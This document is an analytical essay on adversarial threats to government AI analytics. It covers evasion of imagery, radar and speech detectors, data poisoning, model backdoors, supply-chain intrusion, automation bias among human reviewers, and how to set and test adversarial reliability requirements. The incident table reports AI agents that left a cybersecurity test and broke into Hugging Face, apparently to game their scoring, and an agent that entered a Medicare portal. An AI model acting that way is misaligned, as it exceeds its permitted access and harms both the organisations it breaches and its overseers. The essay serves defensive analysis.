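The case for worrying about attacks on government analytics has four premises:

1. Agencies depend on the analytic.
2. Adversaries can reach its data or its suppliers.
3. The analytic fails when they do.
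4. Attacking it is worth their while.

All four conditions have to hold for the same system. Suppose an official puts the chance of dependence at 90%, the chance of access given dependence at 80%, and the chance of failure given access at 70%. If the official then puts the chance that an attack would be worthwhile at 10%, the chance that all four hold is about 5%. If that last estimate is 60% instead, the combined chance is about 30%.

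The evidence for the first three premises is fairly good, at least for some systems. US forces have rebuilt their targeting around Maven, benefits offices have to accept claims from strangers, and researchers have made almost every kind of model fail. The evidence that attacking an analytic is worthwhile is much weaker, and most sceptics focus on this premise. They argue that an adversary can usually get the same result more easily by other means.

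### Attackers who don't need gradients

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that real attackers use simple tactics rather than the gradient calculations common in research on evasion. They searched the AI Incident Database and found no incident that involved such calculations.

They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company's phishing detector, a deep learning model that identifies websites built to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

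The sample contained only pages that the detector was uncertain about. A successful gradient attack could make the detector confidently call a page harmless, and such a page would not have been in the sample. The data show that simple tricks can cause problems for a modern detector, but they don't rule out the use of complicated ones. In their slides, the researchers wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

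In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries therefore leaves out the time of skilled people, which may be an attacker's main expense. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

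Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as repeated queries, and the system does not respond immediately. A spammer who fooled one model would still have to get past the other layers.

Later work reaches similar conclusions. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* reports that query attacks are less effective against commercial cloud services than earlier papers claimed. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of models that detect network intrusions, says that nobody has concrete evidence of an intruder using gradients to evade detection, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese for this and isn't an independent search.

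### Whether a defence is worth its cost

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) treat the problem as a business decision. They define exposure to an attack as its probability multiplied by its cost, then compare an ordinary model with a robust one, which resists attack but makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Let c_a be the cost of an error on an attack and c_n the cost of an ordinary error. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and their equation gives the robust model the same accuracy on attacks as on other inputs. Leaving out the cost of training, the robust model is worth having if

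c_a × p × (A − z) > c_n × (1 − p) × z.

The left side is the harm the robust model prevents by resisting attacks, and the right side is the harm from its extra mistakes. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the condition simplifies to z < A × p. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, the owner should give up no more than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy.

How much accuracy an agency should give up depends heavily on whether one error does far more harm than another. Suppose only one picture in 10,000 contains a deliberately disguised launcher. If missing it does no more harm than an ordinary error, the agency should give up less than a hundredth of a percentage point of accuracy. If missing it does 1,000 times as much harm, the agency could give up as much as 8.6 points. Nobody has published the frequency of such disguises or the relative harm of missing one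 for a government analytic, so an agency would need to estimate both before it could use the formula to decide.

Raff and colleagues also rate attacks by type and by how much the attacker knows. They call evasion realistic when the attacker has partial or little knowledge, and consider most attacks that need full knowledge impractical. They treat attacks that extract training data as solvable, mainly through differential privacy, and rate poisoning as unrealistic. These ratings are their own judgement, and for poisoning they simply set the probability near zero. Souly and colleagues' later experiment with 250 documents makes the poisoning rating look too confident for language models trained on public text.

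Finally, they examined eight reported cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public collection of attacks on AI systems. Many were academic tests or flaws that researchers reported to the company concerned. They thought measures outside the model could have greatly reduced the risk in most cases.

Their advice is for the average company, however. They make an exception for governments, because the adversaries are states that can pursue many kinds of attack at once, and also for banks and for suppliers whose models many customers use. A contractor that sells detection models to an intelligence agency falls into two of these categories.

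### Hiding one object from three sensors

Of the three studies, RAND's is the closest to the problem a military agency faces. Zhang and colleagues imagined an enemy trying to hide a valuable object from US software that analyses ordinary images, radar images and intercepted speech. They tested what the enemy would need to know and whether the enemy could carry out an attack in the field.

Their first experiment used a classifier of small photographs that was 73% accurate. An attacker with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy to 8%, and one who had to guess the design and collect separate training data cut it to 18%. This supports the premise that models fail, although the attacker could digitally alter every pixel.

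Delivering an attack physically was much harder. In a desert trial, apparently the same one Hartnett and colleagues described, printed patterns interfered with a drone's detection of a Jeep only when the drone was below about 100 feet. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at realistic distances a pattern might have to be the size of a football field.

They add that even a pattern that hid the vehicle in 99% of video frames, at 30 frames a second, would let the detector find it every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors in different frames are independent. But successive frames show the same vehicle under the same pattern from nearly the same angle, so the detector could miss it for much longer.

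Adding simulated small metal reflectors to vehicles in radar images reduced a detector's average precision from 57% to 32%, but retraining on images with reflectors brought it back to 56%. Reflectors also show up as bright spots that might attract an analyst's attention.

The speech test compared a calculated attack with cruder changes to recordings. Speaker-identification software was right 82% of the time on the original recordings. The calculated attack reduced this to 70%, and adding static reduced it to 56%. Slightly lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32%, without a difference that people could hear. The comparison is unfair because the calculated attack's inventors designed it to fool transcription software, not speaker identification. Zhang and colleagues note that newer attacks on speaker recognition had worked over the air in 70% to 100% of laboratory tests, though usually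 in quiet rooms.

One study concludes that attacks designed to hide objects are less of a risk to the Pentagon than academic research implies, partly because ordinary concealment costs less. The study does not cover attacks that require breaking into a network. It also leaves out decoys, partly because of its sponsor's preference.

In all three studies, the argument that adversaries have simpler methods does not make the analytic more trustworthy. If an ordinary tarpaulin can hide a launcher, an agency has less reason to fear attacks that rely on gradient calculations, but it still misses the launcher.

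### Which replies can be tested

One reply to the sceptics is that a successful attack leaves little trace. For example, if a disguised launcher produces no alert, nobody looks at the image. Zhang and colleagues accept that this puts the defender at a disadvantage.

An agency can partly test the reply by checking random samples of material that the model did not flag, a practice Raff and colleagues recommend to everyone. If experts check 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged pictures and find no disguised objects, the agency can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contains one, provided the experts would recognise it. Such checks might reveal a fraud ring that files many claims, but would probably miss an army's single disguised launcher in a million pictures.

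Another reply is that the attacked systems may be classified. The public can't test this, but an inspector with the right clearances could count the incidents and publish a total without naming systems. Even outside classified work, organisations don't share information freely. CSET and Stanford held a workshop on AI vulnerabilities in July 2022, and its topics included the barriers to sharing accurate information about them, according to CSET (2023). Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre where AI developers and security agencies would exchange reports of threats.

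Secrecy makes the lack of public cases weaker evidence of safety, but secrecy isn't evidence that attacks have happened. Suppose an official thinks attacks are equally likely to be common or rare. Suppose also that the public record is certain to contain no state attacks if they are rare, and 80% likely to contain none if they are common. Finding none should then lower the official's estimate that attacks are common only from 50% to 44%.

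The last reply is that the money and time these attacks require have changed since 2022. Agencies now use language models, which an adversary can attack with ordinary words, and Nasr and colleagues automated much of the search for words that work. This reply is the easiest to test, since researchers could repeat the 2021 phishing contest with current tools and record the money and hours each team spent. An agency could also give two teams equal budgets, one to deceive a model and the other to break into the platform. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a version of this, in which intelligence agencies test the security of AI companies' infrastructure and private specialists try to poison leading models.

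Even if attacks on models become easier, they won't necessarily become more common, because AI may also make ordinary intrusion easier and adversaries choose between the two.

Wendt wrote in 2022 that there was little evidence of open attacks but expected them to become common soon. The public record since then doesn't show that attacks on government analytics have become common. Banerjee and Aarne concede that states are unlikely to sabotage AI models at present capability levels. They note that past state sabotage targeted weapons programmes and critical infrastructure, as when the Stuxnet malware attacked Iran's nuclear programme. They expect AI to become a comparable target.

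### How an ordinary intruder gets in

Someone who breaks into a platform can change its findings without fooling any model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that, for an attacker with access, cyber attacks on a system's AI are often more practical than mathematical ones. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls strong cyber defence the first protection against many, and probably most, attacks on AI.

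The simplest route is a stolen credential, such as a password or the digital token that keeps a user logged in. If an analyst types a password into a fake login page, the thief can enter the platform as that analyst. The model would still work correctly, but the thief might delete every alert for one road, or raise the detection threshold there until the trucks no longer appear.

The damage from a stolen account depends on what the account can do. Suppose 2,000 people use a platform but only 50 need to edit its alerts, and each account has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year. The chance that a thief gets at least one account that can edit alerts that year is about 5% if only those 50 have permission, and about 86% if all 2,000 do. Removing excess permissions prevents many of these cases without any change to the model.

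Platforms also run code from other companies. A flaw in a mapping application may give an intruder whatever access that application has. An intruder who breaks into the supplier can hide malicious code in an update, which customers then install.

Model repositories, the websites where developers share trained models, create a similar danger. An attacker might upload a harmful model under a name similar to a popular model's, or take over a trusted developer's account. Some model files can include code that runs when somebody loads them, so the agency's computer may be compromised before the model has classified anything. Files that contain only parameters may still have a backdoor in those parameters.

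A digital signature lets an agency check who supplied a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Raff and colleagues suggest signing each training picture together with its label, so that later changes to either would invalidate the signature. This would stop an intruder from secretly changing stored labels, but it would not stop a dishonest labeller, whose false label gets a valid signature, or an army that stages the scene before the satellite photographs it.

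Intrusion can be an alternative to attacking a model, but it can also make such an attack easier. Raff and colleagues describe a facial recognition service that exposed its code and training data through a badly configured web server. Anyone who found them could have used them to understand the model much better and design an evasion attack. An intruder might also want to plant a backdoor in the model, since it could keep working after the agency changes every password. Other attacks don't require intrusion, such as a foreign army covering its trucks to avoid detection.

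### The Army's memo on its command prototype

A 2025 US Army memo shows how these weaknesses can occur together. On July 18 that year, the Army announced a $99.6 million contract for a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), which connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders through shared data. Anduril leads the contractor team, which includes Palantir, according to Defense News' *Anduril wins $100M deal to build US Army's next-gen C2 ecosystem* (2025).

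Seven weeks later, Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the Army's information office, signed a memo that found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls", according to Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. Stone, writing for Reuters, quotes the memo as saying "we cannot control who sees what". The memo also said the Army could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure, and recommended treating the prototype as "very high risk".

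Particle.news' news summary *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'* reports that any authorised user could reach all the data, the system did not log users' activity, and several third-party applications had serious vulnerabilities. Chiulli warned that an adversary could gain lasting access without detection.

The developers, Anduril and Palantir, disputed the memo. Anduril called it an outdated picture of the program, according to Stone. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Leo Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, said the Army had fixed most of the problems within days or weeks, though one application still needed work. Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time since July* (2025) also reports a complaint that people should have discussed the concerns instead of putting them in a memo.

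These accounts can all be true. An early prototype may have had serious flaws that its developers soon fixed, and third-party applications can be vulnerable when Palantir's own code isn't. But the companies have an interest in playing down the problem, and their statements are not test results. Outsiders know about the flaws only because of the written memo.

The memo describes weaknesses, and none of the accounts reports that an adversary used them. Without activity logs, though, the Army would have had trouble detecting such use. The question has since become more important. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, with Palantir, to lead the system's data layer beyond the prototype. Soldiers used NGC2 in a large exercise in California the following month, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*.

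### The public record to December 2026

The table lists some of the better-known public cases. An attack is a deliberate attempt to cause harm or gain an unfair advantage. A demonstration shows that an attack works and is not meant to do damage. A discovered weakness is a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited, and an accident is harm or intrusion that nobody intended.

| Case | What happened | Kind |
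|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay, 2016 | Twitter users taught a chatbot to write racist messages | Attack |
| Uber test car, 2018 | The car killed a pedestrian after its software repeatedly changed its classification of her | Accident |
| Hospital scans, 2019 | Researchers intercepted and altered scans in a working hospital | Demonstration |
| Cylance antivirus, 2019 | Researchers added text from trusted programs to malicious files, which the model then passed | Demonstration |
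| Google Maps, 2020 | An artist pulled a cart of phones along a street to create a false traffic jam | Demonstration |
| Facial recognition service, 2020 | A web server exposed code and training data | Discovered weakness |
| ID.me, 2020 | Fraudsters used masks and deepfakes to claim US unemployment benefits | Attack |
| Chinese tax office, reported 2021 | Fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass face checks and obtained $77 million | Attack |
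| Pravda network, since 2023 | Websites published pro-Russian articles in bulk, possibly to influence chatbots | Suspected attack |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | A researcher planted text that entered the model's training data | Demonstration |
| Army NGC2, 2025 | An Army memo found poor access control and no activity logs | Discovered weakness |
| Copying campaigns, 2026 | US developers accused Chinese companies of copying their models | Alleged attack |
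| Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI agents left a cybersecurity test and broke into the company | Accident |
| Australian Medicare portal | An AI agent gained access to the portal | Accident, unless somebody directed it |

The two clearest attacks on government analytics are the frauds against face checks, and neither required knowing a model's parameters. Raff and colleagues think the Chinese office could have prevented much of its loss by registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key. None of the cases is a confirmed state attack that made a military or intelligence analytic produce a wrong result.

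Banerjee and Aarne count the DeepSeek case as an attack already happening in the wild. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek collected it for training. Users could then get around the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1 model. The case is important because one person outside the company apparently poisoned a widely used model. But it is best classed as a demonstration on a live product, because Pliny helped write the account that Banerjee and Aarne cite, and the attack loosened the model's safeguards rather than corrupting a finding for an agency.

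OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a large model repository. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how they would be scored on a test. No state directed them, and they were not trying to make a government model misread its data. The case still matters to agencies because they may download models from a repository that an intruder has entered.

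The Medicare case involved a portal that people use to access services and records. Entering the portal could threaten confidentiality, but it doesn't by itself corrupt an analytic, and an agent's presence there isn't evidence that a state sent it. Both incidents are better evidence about the security of ordinary computer systems and control over AI agents than about whether states attack the models that agencies depend on.

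## What human review can catch

Agencies and their suppliers often argue that model errors are tolerable because a person makes the final decision and will catch them before they do harm. For example, analysts validate the labels that Maven's models produce, and US policy requires human judgement in the use of force.

Human review can catch a model's error only if the reviewer can see the error, has evidence that doesn't come from the model, has time to examine it, and is willing to overrule the model. An officer who receives a picture with a box around a supposed launcher may meet all four conditions, and can reject the flag after seeing that the object is a fuel truck. But when the model misses a launcher, the officer receives no picture to review.

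### A hundred launchers among 100,000 objects

Suppose a platform examines 100,000 objects a day, 100 of which are missile launchers. The model finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Analysts then receive 1,094 flags, of which 95 (8.7%) are correct and 999 are false. Five analysts spending two minutes on each flag could check them all in a little over seven hours. If they judged every picture correctly, their final list would contain 95 real launchers and no false alarms.

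Then the adversary finds a cover that halves the number of launchers the model detects. The model still raises 999 false alarms, so the total number of alerts falls only to about 1,046. The number of false alarms would typically vary by about 30 from one day to the next by chance, and bad weather could change it more, so the drop would probably not worry anyone. The reviewers still remove every false alarm, but the platform now misses 52 or 53 launchers a day instead of five.

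The number of confirmed launchers does halve, and an agency should track it. But the number would also halve if the adversary had moved half its launchers elsewhere. The adversary could also keep the number steady by deploying 48 decoys good enough to fool the reviewers.

Removing false alarms is still valuable, because an object flagged as a launcher might be a bus. Finding every missed launcher by hand would require more than 400 analysts to look at all 100,000 objects.

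### Trusting a model too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the system raised no alert. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a system's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

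People can die when operators rely on a faulty automated system or reject a correct one. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot air defence missiles killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to faults in the automatic identification of aircraft and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

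False alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes in a short review of the research. Reviewers in the launcher example see more than ten false flags for every correct one, so they may start rejecting flags too quickly. If they rejected one real launcher in five, their list would shrink from 95 launchers to 76, even if the adversary did nothing.

A more accurate model won't necessarily reduce automation bias errors. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more of them with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. An adversary who saves a new way of hiding their activity for when it matters most therefore benefits from the trust that reviewers have built up in the model by then.

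### Experiments on identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong, and were told it came from an AI or a human analyst. They could change their answer after seeing it.

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was highest, at 25%, among people with some background and lowest, at 16%, among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so these rates don't show how often bad advice misled people.

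Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment, all aged 25 or under with some university education. This time they counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of trials and civilians in 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

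Military training may explain the gap, but the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians. The result is encouraging about young officers who have a clear image and a printed guide, but it is weaker evidence about how a tired analyst would do with a blurred image.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. These two figures look unreliable. The researchers say they used trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they list 516 trials for the cadets. That is nearly all the trials in which cadets would have received AI advice of any kind, which should number about 524 given 236 cadets, five easier rounds and AI advice in four of the nine conditions. The researchers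 therefore seem to have included cadets who were right the first time and kept their answer when the AI agreed, even though this isn't aversion to the AI's advice.

Neither experiment tested errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The results bear on how officers might handle the 1,094 flags but not on the launchers that the model misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies of older automated systems in aviation and monitoring whose users overlooked problems that the systems had failed to flag. It adds that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

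### Reviewers with the evidence on screen

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, including the errors. The original table was on the screen, so every reviewer had independent evidence.

The reviewers caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong cell, but just 31% of the errors they couldn't spot without understanding the rules for which emissions counted. Similarly, an imagery analyst would probably reject a flag on an empty field far more often than a flag on a good decoy.

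Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of reviewers made no difference. Reviewers who were sceptical of AI did better than enthusiasts. The sceptics rejected more correct figures but caught enough extra errors to make up for it.

Beck and colleagues also made overruling the AI harder for half the reviewers, who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one. These reviewers missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others. This difference disappeared in the researchers' fuller statistical model. An agency that makes analysts fill in a form to reject a flag, but lets them accept one with a click, should expect them to reject fewer flags, both correct and mistaken.

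Blame may also affect reviewers' willingness to act. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. A reviewer who expects to be judged this way has a reason to reject a doubtful target, but little reason to look for targets that nobody flagged.

### Analysts using language models

A language model can help an analyst who is short of time. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025), 29 German soldiers had 30 minutes to answer questions about a 2017 poison gas attack in Syria, using 50 news articles. Fourteen of them had a tool that answered questions and summarised articles, while the other 15 had only a keyword search. The soldiers with the tool scored 18.2 points on average, compared with 11.5 for the others. Their probability estimates were also closer to those of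 seven experienced analysts, whose answers served as the standard.

The tool helped with short factual questions. It made no significant difference on questions that needed an argument, where the evidence was less clear. One of the researchers works for the AI company Aleph Alpha, and the groups were small. More importantly for review, Nitzl and colleagues planted no false output, so the experiment doesn't show whether the soldiers would have noticed a summary that left something out.

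Other studies suggest they might not have. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models could improve people's security decisions but also led to over-reliance and less independent thinking. Adding a reviewer can also make the result worse. In a study covered by PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, people working with an AI scored lower on a test than the AI did alone, because they sometimes accepted its wrong answers and overruled its right ones.

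Defense One (2026) reports that Wharton researchers found users of language models spending less and less time checking the results. It also quotes a researcher, Dehghani, who argues that the models' tendency to give likely answers discourages experienced analysts from using the intuitive methods that find rare exceptions, such as a disguised launcher. Dehghani's claim about analysts is an argument rather than a measured result.

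Haste makes these problems worse. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to think about. US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. One team checking them one at a time that day would have had 86 seconds for each, while twenty teams dividing the work would have had almost half an hour per target. CSIS doesn't say how many reviewers there were or how many targets they had checked before the war, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers had enough time.

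Screen design can save some of that time. *Trusting the Tool* cites research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task alone. A box around an object in a picture is easy to check, but a one-page brief is easy to check only if each claim links to the passage or picture behind it.

### Sampling what the model did not flag

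Raff and colleagues recommend random checks of unflagged material, which can reveal missed launchers only if the samples are large enough. After the attack in the example, about 98,950 unflagged objects include 52 or 53 launchers, about one in 1,900. Analysts who checked 1,000 of these objects at random would have a 41% chance of finding at least one launcher. For a 95% chance, they would have to check about 5,500, five times the number of flagged objects.

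If the adversary keeps using the cover, the agency can spread this work over ten days, reviewing 550 objects a day. It also needs a sample from before the attack for comparison, because the model was already missing five launchers a day and a sample of 5,500 would have found at least one of them about a quarter of the time.

Analysts can find missed launchers with fewer checks if they know where to look. Suppose 2,000 of the unflagged objects are near known bases and include 26 of the missed launchers. Checking about 220 of these objects would give a 95% chance of finding at least one launcher. But an adversary who learned of this would move its launchers away from the bases, so part of the sample should stay random. Checking objects that scored just below the threshold also takes little work, though a good disguise may push a launcher's score far lower.

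### Planting known cases

An agency can also plant pictures of launchers in the incoming data and check whether the model and the reviewers catch them. If the model flags 95 of 100 planted launchers and the reviewers then reject 19 of the 95, the agency learns that its reviewers miss more launchers than its model does. It has to mark the planted pictures in its records so that nobody passes one on as a real target.

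Planted pictures test only the disguises that the agency knows about. If the pictures all predate the adversary's new cover, the model will still find 95 of 100 planted launchers while missing more than half of the real ones. A good score on planted pictures is therefore no reason to stop sampling.

The evidence that planted errors also keep reviewers alert is weak. Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, and this had no meaningful effect on how well people checked the next seven.

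Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation has better support, and *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced over-reliance. However, a reviewer who receives only flagged pictures already knows what the model concluded. The agency could avoid this by mixing the day's 1,094 flagged pictures with 550 unflagged and 100 planted ones, and hiding the model's labels until the reviewer has answered. At two minutes a picture, this would require eight analysts a day instead of five.

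### Evidence from outside the model

A second analyst can correct the first one's mistakes but can't find a launcher in a picture that neither of them receives. Another sensor can still detect that launcher. If a radar system found 60% of launchers whether or not they were under the new cover, it would find 31 or 32 of those the picture model missed, and the two systems together would find about 79 of the 100. The radar would also raise false alarms, which someone would have to check.

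Officials seem to want this kind of support. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, found that decision-makers were more willing to trust intelligence produced with AI when other sources they could interpret confirmed it, according to techUK's summary (2024). That trust is justified only if the adversary can't also influence those other sources.

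### Staff who can work without the platform

Sampling depends on analysts who can find a launcher in a picture when no box marks it. An analyst who has looked only at flagged pictures for five years may have lost that skill, and a new recruit may never have learned it.

Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University raises a similar worry about written analysis in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), an essay in the CIA's journal. Junior analysts learn judgement partly by arguing over drafts with their mentors, and they may do less of this if an AI helps write the drafts. She recommends that analysts record which parts of a product came from AI and what prompts they used. These records would at least show how much of the reasoning was their own. She asks how agencies can prevent skills from deteriorating but presents no data on whether skills have deteriorated.

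An agency could collect those data itself. Once a month it could switch the model off for a few hours, give analysts unmarked pictures that contain known launchers, and record how many they find and how long they take. The agency could then spot a steady decline in analysts' skills before it needed them in an emergency. The daily sample of unflagged pictures would also give analysts regular practice.

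Practice helps analysts stay skilled at working without the platform, but it doesn't enable them to review every object. Forty analysts working without it could look at 9,600 of the 100,000 objects in an eight-hour shift, so someone would have to decide which nine tenths to ignore. The monthly exercise should include that decision because the platform normally makes it.

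## Reliability against an adversary and how it is measured

However well its analysts work, an agency has to decide how well the model itself must perform against someone who is trying to defeat it. Adversarial reliability is the lowest probability of a correct result over all the actions that a stated adversary can take:

R(A) = min P(correct result | a), over every action a in A.

A is the set of actions the adversary can take, including doing nothing. The probability covers what the adversary doesn't control, such as weather, sensor noise and the angle of the satellite.

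Suppose a foreign army has four ways to park a missile launcher. The detector finds 95% of launchers left in the open, 91% of those smeared with mud, 88% of those under ordinary netting, and 48% of those under a pattern that the army designed using a substitute detector. The detector's adversarial reliability is 48%, because the army can use the pattern every time.

An agency that tested only the first three actions would report 88%. Testing another action can lower this figure but never raise it, so, apart from chance, the tested value is an upper limit on the true value.

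### How it differs from accuracy, robustness, security and assurance

Average accuracy depends on how often each case occurs in the test set. If 1% of the test launchers had the designed pattern and the rest stood in the open, the detector would find 94.5% of them overall. Even an average over attacks can be well above the result for the worst attack. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case results when testers measured the size of changes in several ways. The figure is from a preprint by one researcher and concerns classifiers of small photographs.

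Robustness to natural change is how well a system performs under conditions such as fog, blur or a worn sensor. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, call robustness "condition-specific", because evidence about one type of change doesn't establish performance under another. They want every claim to name the system, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions and the criterion for passing. If a detector keeps 90% accuracy at a stated level of noise, that supports a claim about that noise, but it is little evidence of how the detector performs in fog and even less of how it performs against an army that uses camouflage netting.

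Security of the host software concerns who can get into the platform. The detector could find 95% of launchers under every cover while an intruder with a stolen password deletes the alerts. This lowers R only if A includes breaking into the platform, so the agency has to specify whether its figure describes the model or the whole platform.

Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system meets its requirement. A detector might be highly reliable but lack assurance because nobody has tested it. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish a test, which produces observations, from an audit, which judges whether those observations are enough to support the claim. That judgement depends on what the auditor can access, which may include the code and the developer's internal test results as well as the model.

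The 44 requirements for such audits come from 74 studies and a survey of 128 practitioners, who mostly agreed with them. About 8% of those invited to the survey responded, and nobody has yet tried the requirements in real audits.

### From threat model to requirement

A threat model describes the adversary but doesn't specify how well the system has to perform. The table shows a draft requirement for an imagery detector, with invented figures. The red team is a group of testers who play the adversary.

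| Step | Draft for a launcher detector |
|---|---|
| Decision served | Whether to send a drone for a closer look at a site |
| Tolerable error | Missing at most one battery of four launchers in ten, with no more than 1,500 false alarms per 100,000 objects |
| Adversary and budget | An army with $20,000, six months and a substitute detector, but no access to the real model or the agency's network |
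| Test method | A red team with the same budget designs covers and picks the best, which the agency then photographs on 300 new occasions |
| Pass mark | At most 21 misses in 300, within the false alarm limit |
| Fallback | Radar images of priority sites, and analysts who search those sites by hand |
| Retest | After a new model version, a new sensor, a leak of the parameters or the discovery of a new cover, and at least once a year |

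The decision comes first because a detector may be good enough for one use and not for another. Sending a drone to an empty field wastes an afternoon, but the agency would need a different requirement if it later used the detector to choose targets for a strike.

Officials care about finding batteries, but the test measures the share of individual launchers found. If the detector missed each of a battery's four launchers independently, it would need to find only 44% of launchers to find at least one in 90% of batteries, because 0.56 to the fourth power is about 0.1. But an army would put the same cover on all four, and the detector might then miss all or none. The safe requirement is therefore that the detector find 90% of launchers.

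The pass mark of at most 21 misses in 300 makes it unlikely that a detector will pass by luck. A detector that found 90% of launchers under the cover would miss 30 on average, and would miss 21 or fewer less than 5% of the time. One that found 95% would pass about 95% of the time. A smaller test would fail more good detectors. With only 29 occasions, the agency would have to allow no misses to have the same confidence, and the 95% detector would fail more than three times in four.

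The false alarm limit is necessary because a detector that flagged every object would never miss a launcher. The covers also have to count as evasion, because no image detector could find a launcher parked in a barn.

The fallback needs its own test. It shouldn't share the detector's weakness, so a second detector trained on the same pictures would be a poor choice. In its testing guidance, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) asks teams a related question, whether they have set clear indicators for retiring a capability.

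Owotogbe and colleagues recommend a new assessment when the data, users, attacks, model or conditions of use change. They added a requirement about outside suppliers after two practitioners pointed out that it was missing. For example, a satellite company might change how it compresses images, and the agency's auditors might be unable to examine the new software. The auditors should then state how this limits their conclusion.

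### What a run of failed attacks can prove

Suppose a red team attacks a system 300 times and never succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, p, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. So the agency can be 95% confident that p is below about 1%. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

A 1% success rate is high if the attacker can keep trying. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at that rate succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. This is the worst case consistent with the test. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance would be under 10%. But to be 95% confident that 100 attempts would succeed no more than 5% of the time, the agency would need to see about 5,840 failed attacks in a row. Running that many tests is feasible when a program sends text to a language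 model, but impractical when a team has to fly a drone for each one.

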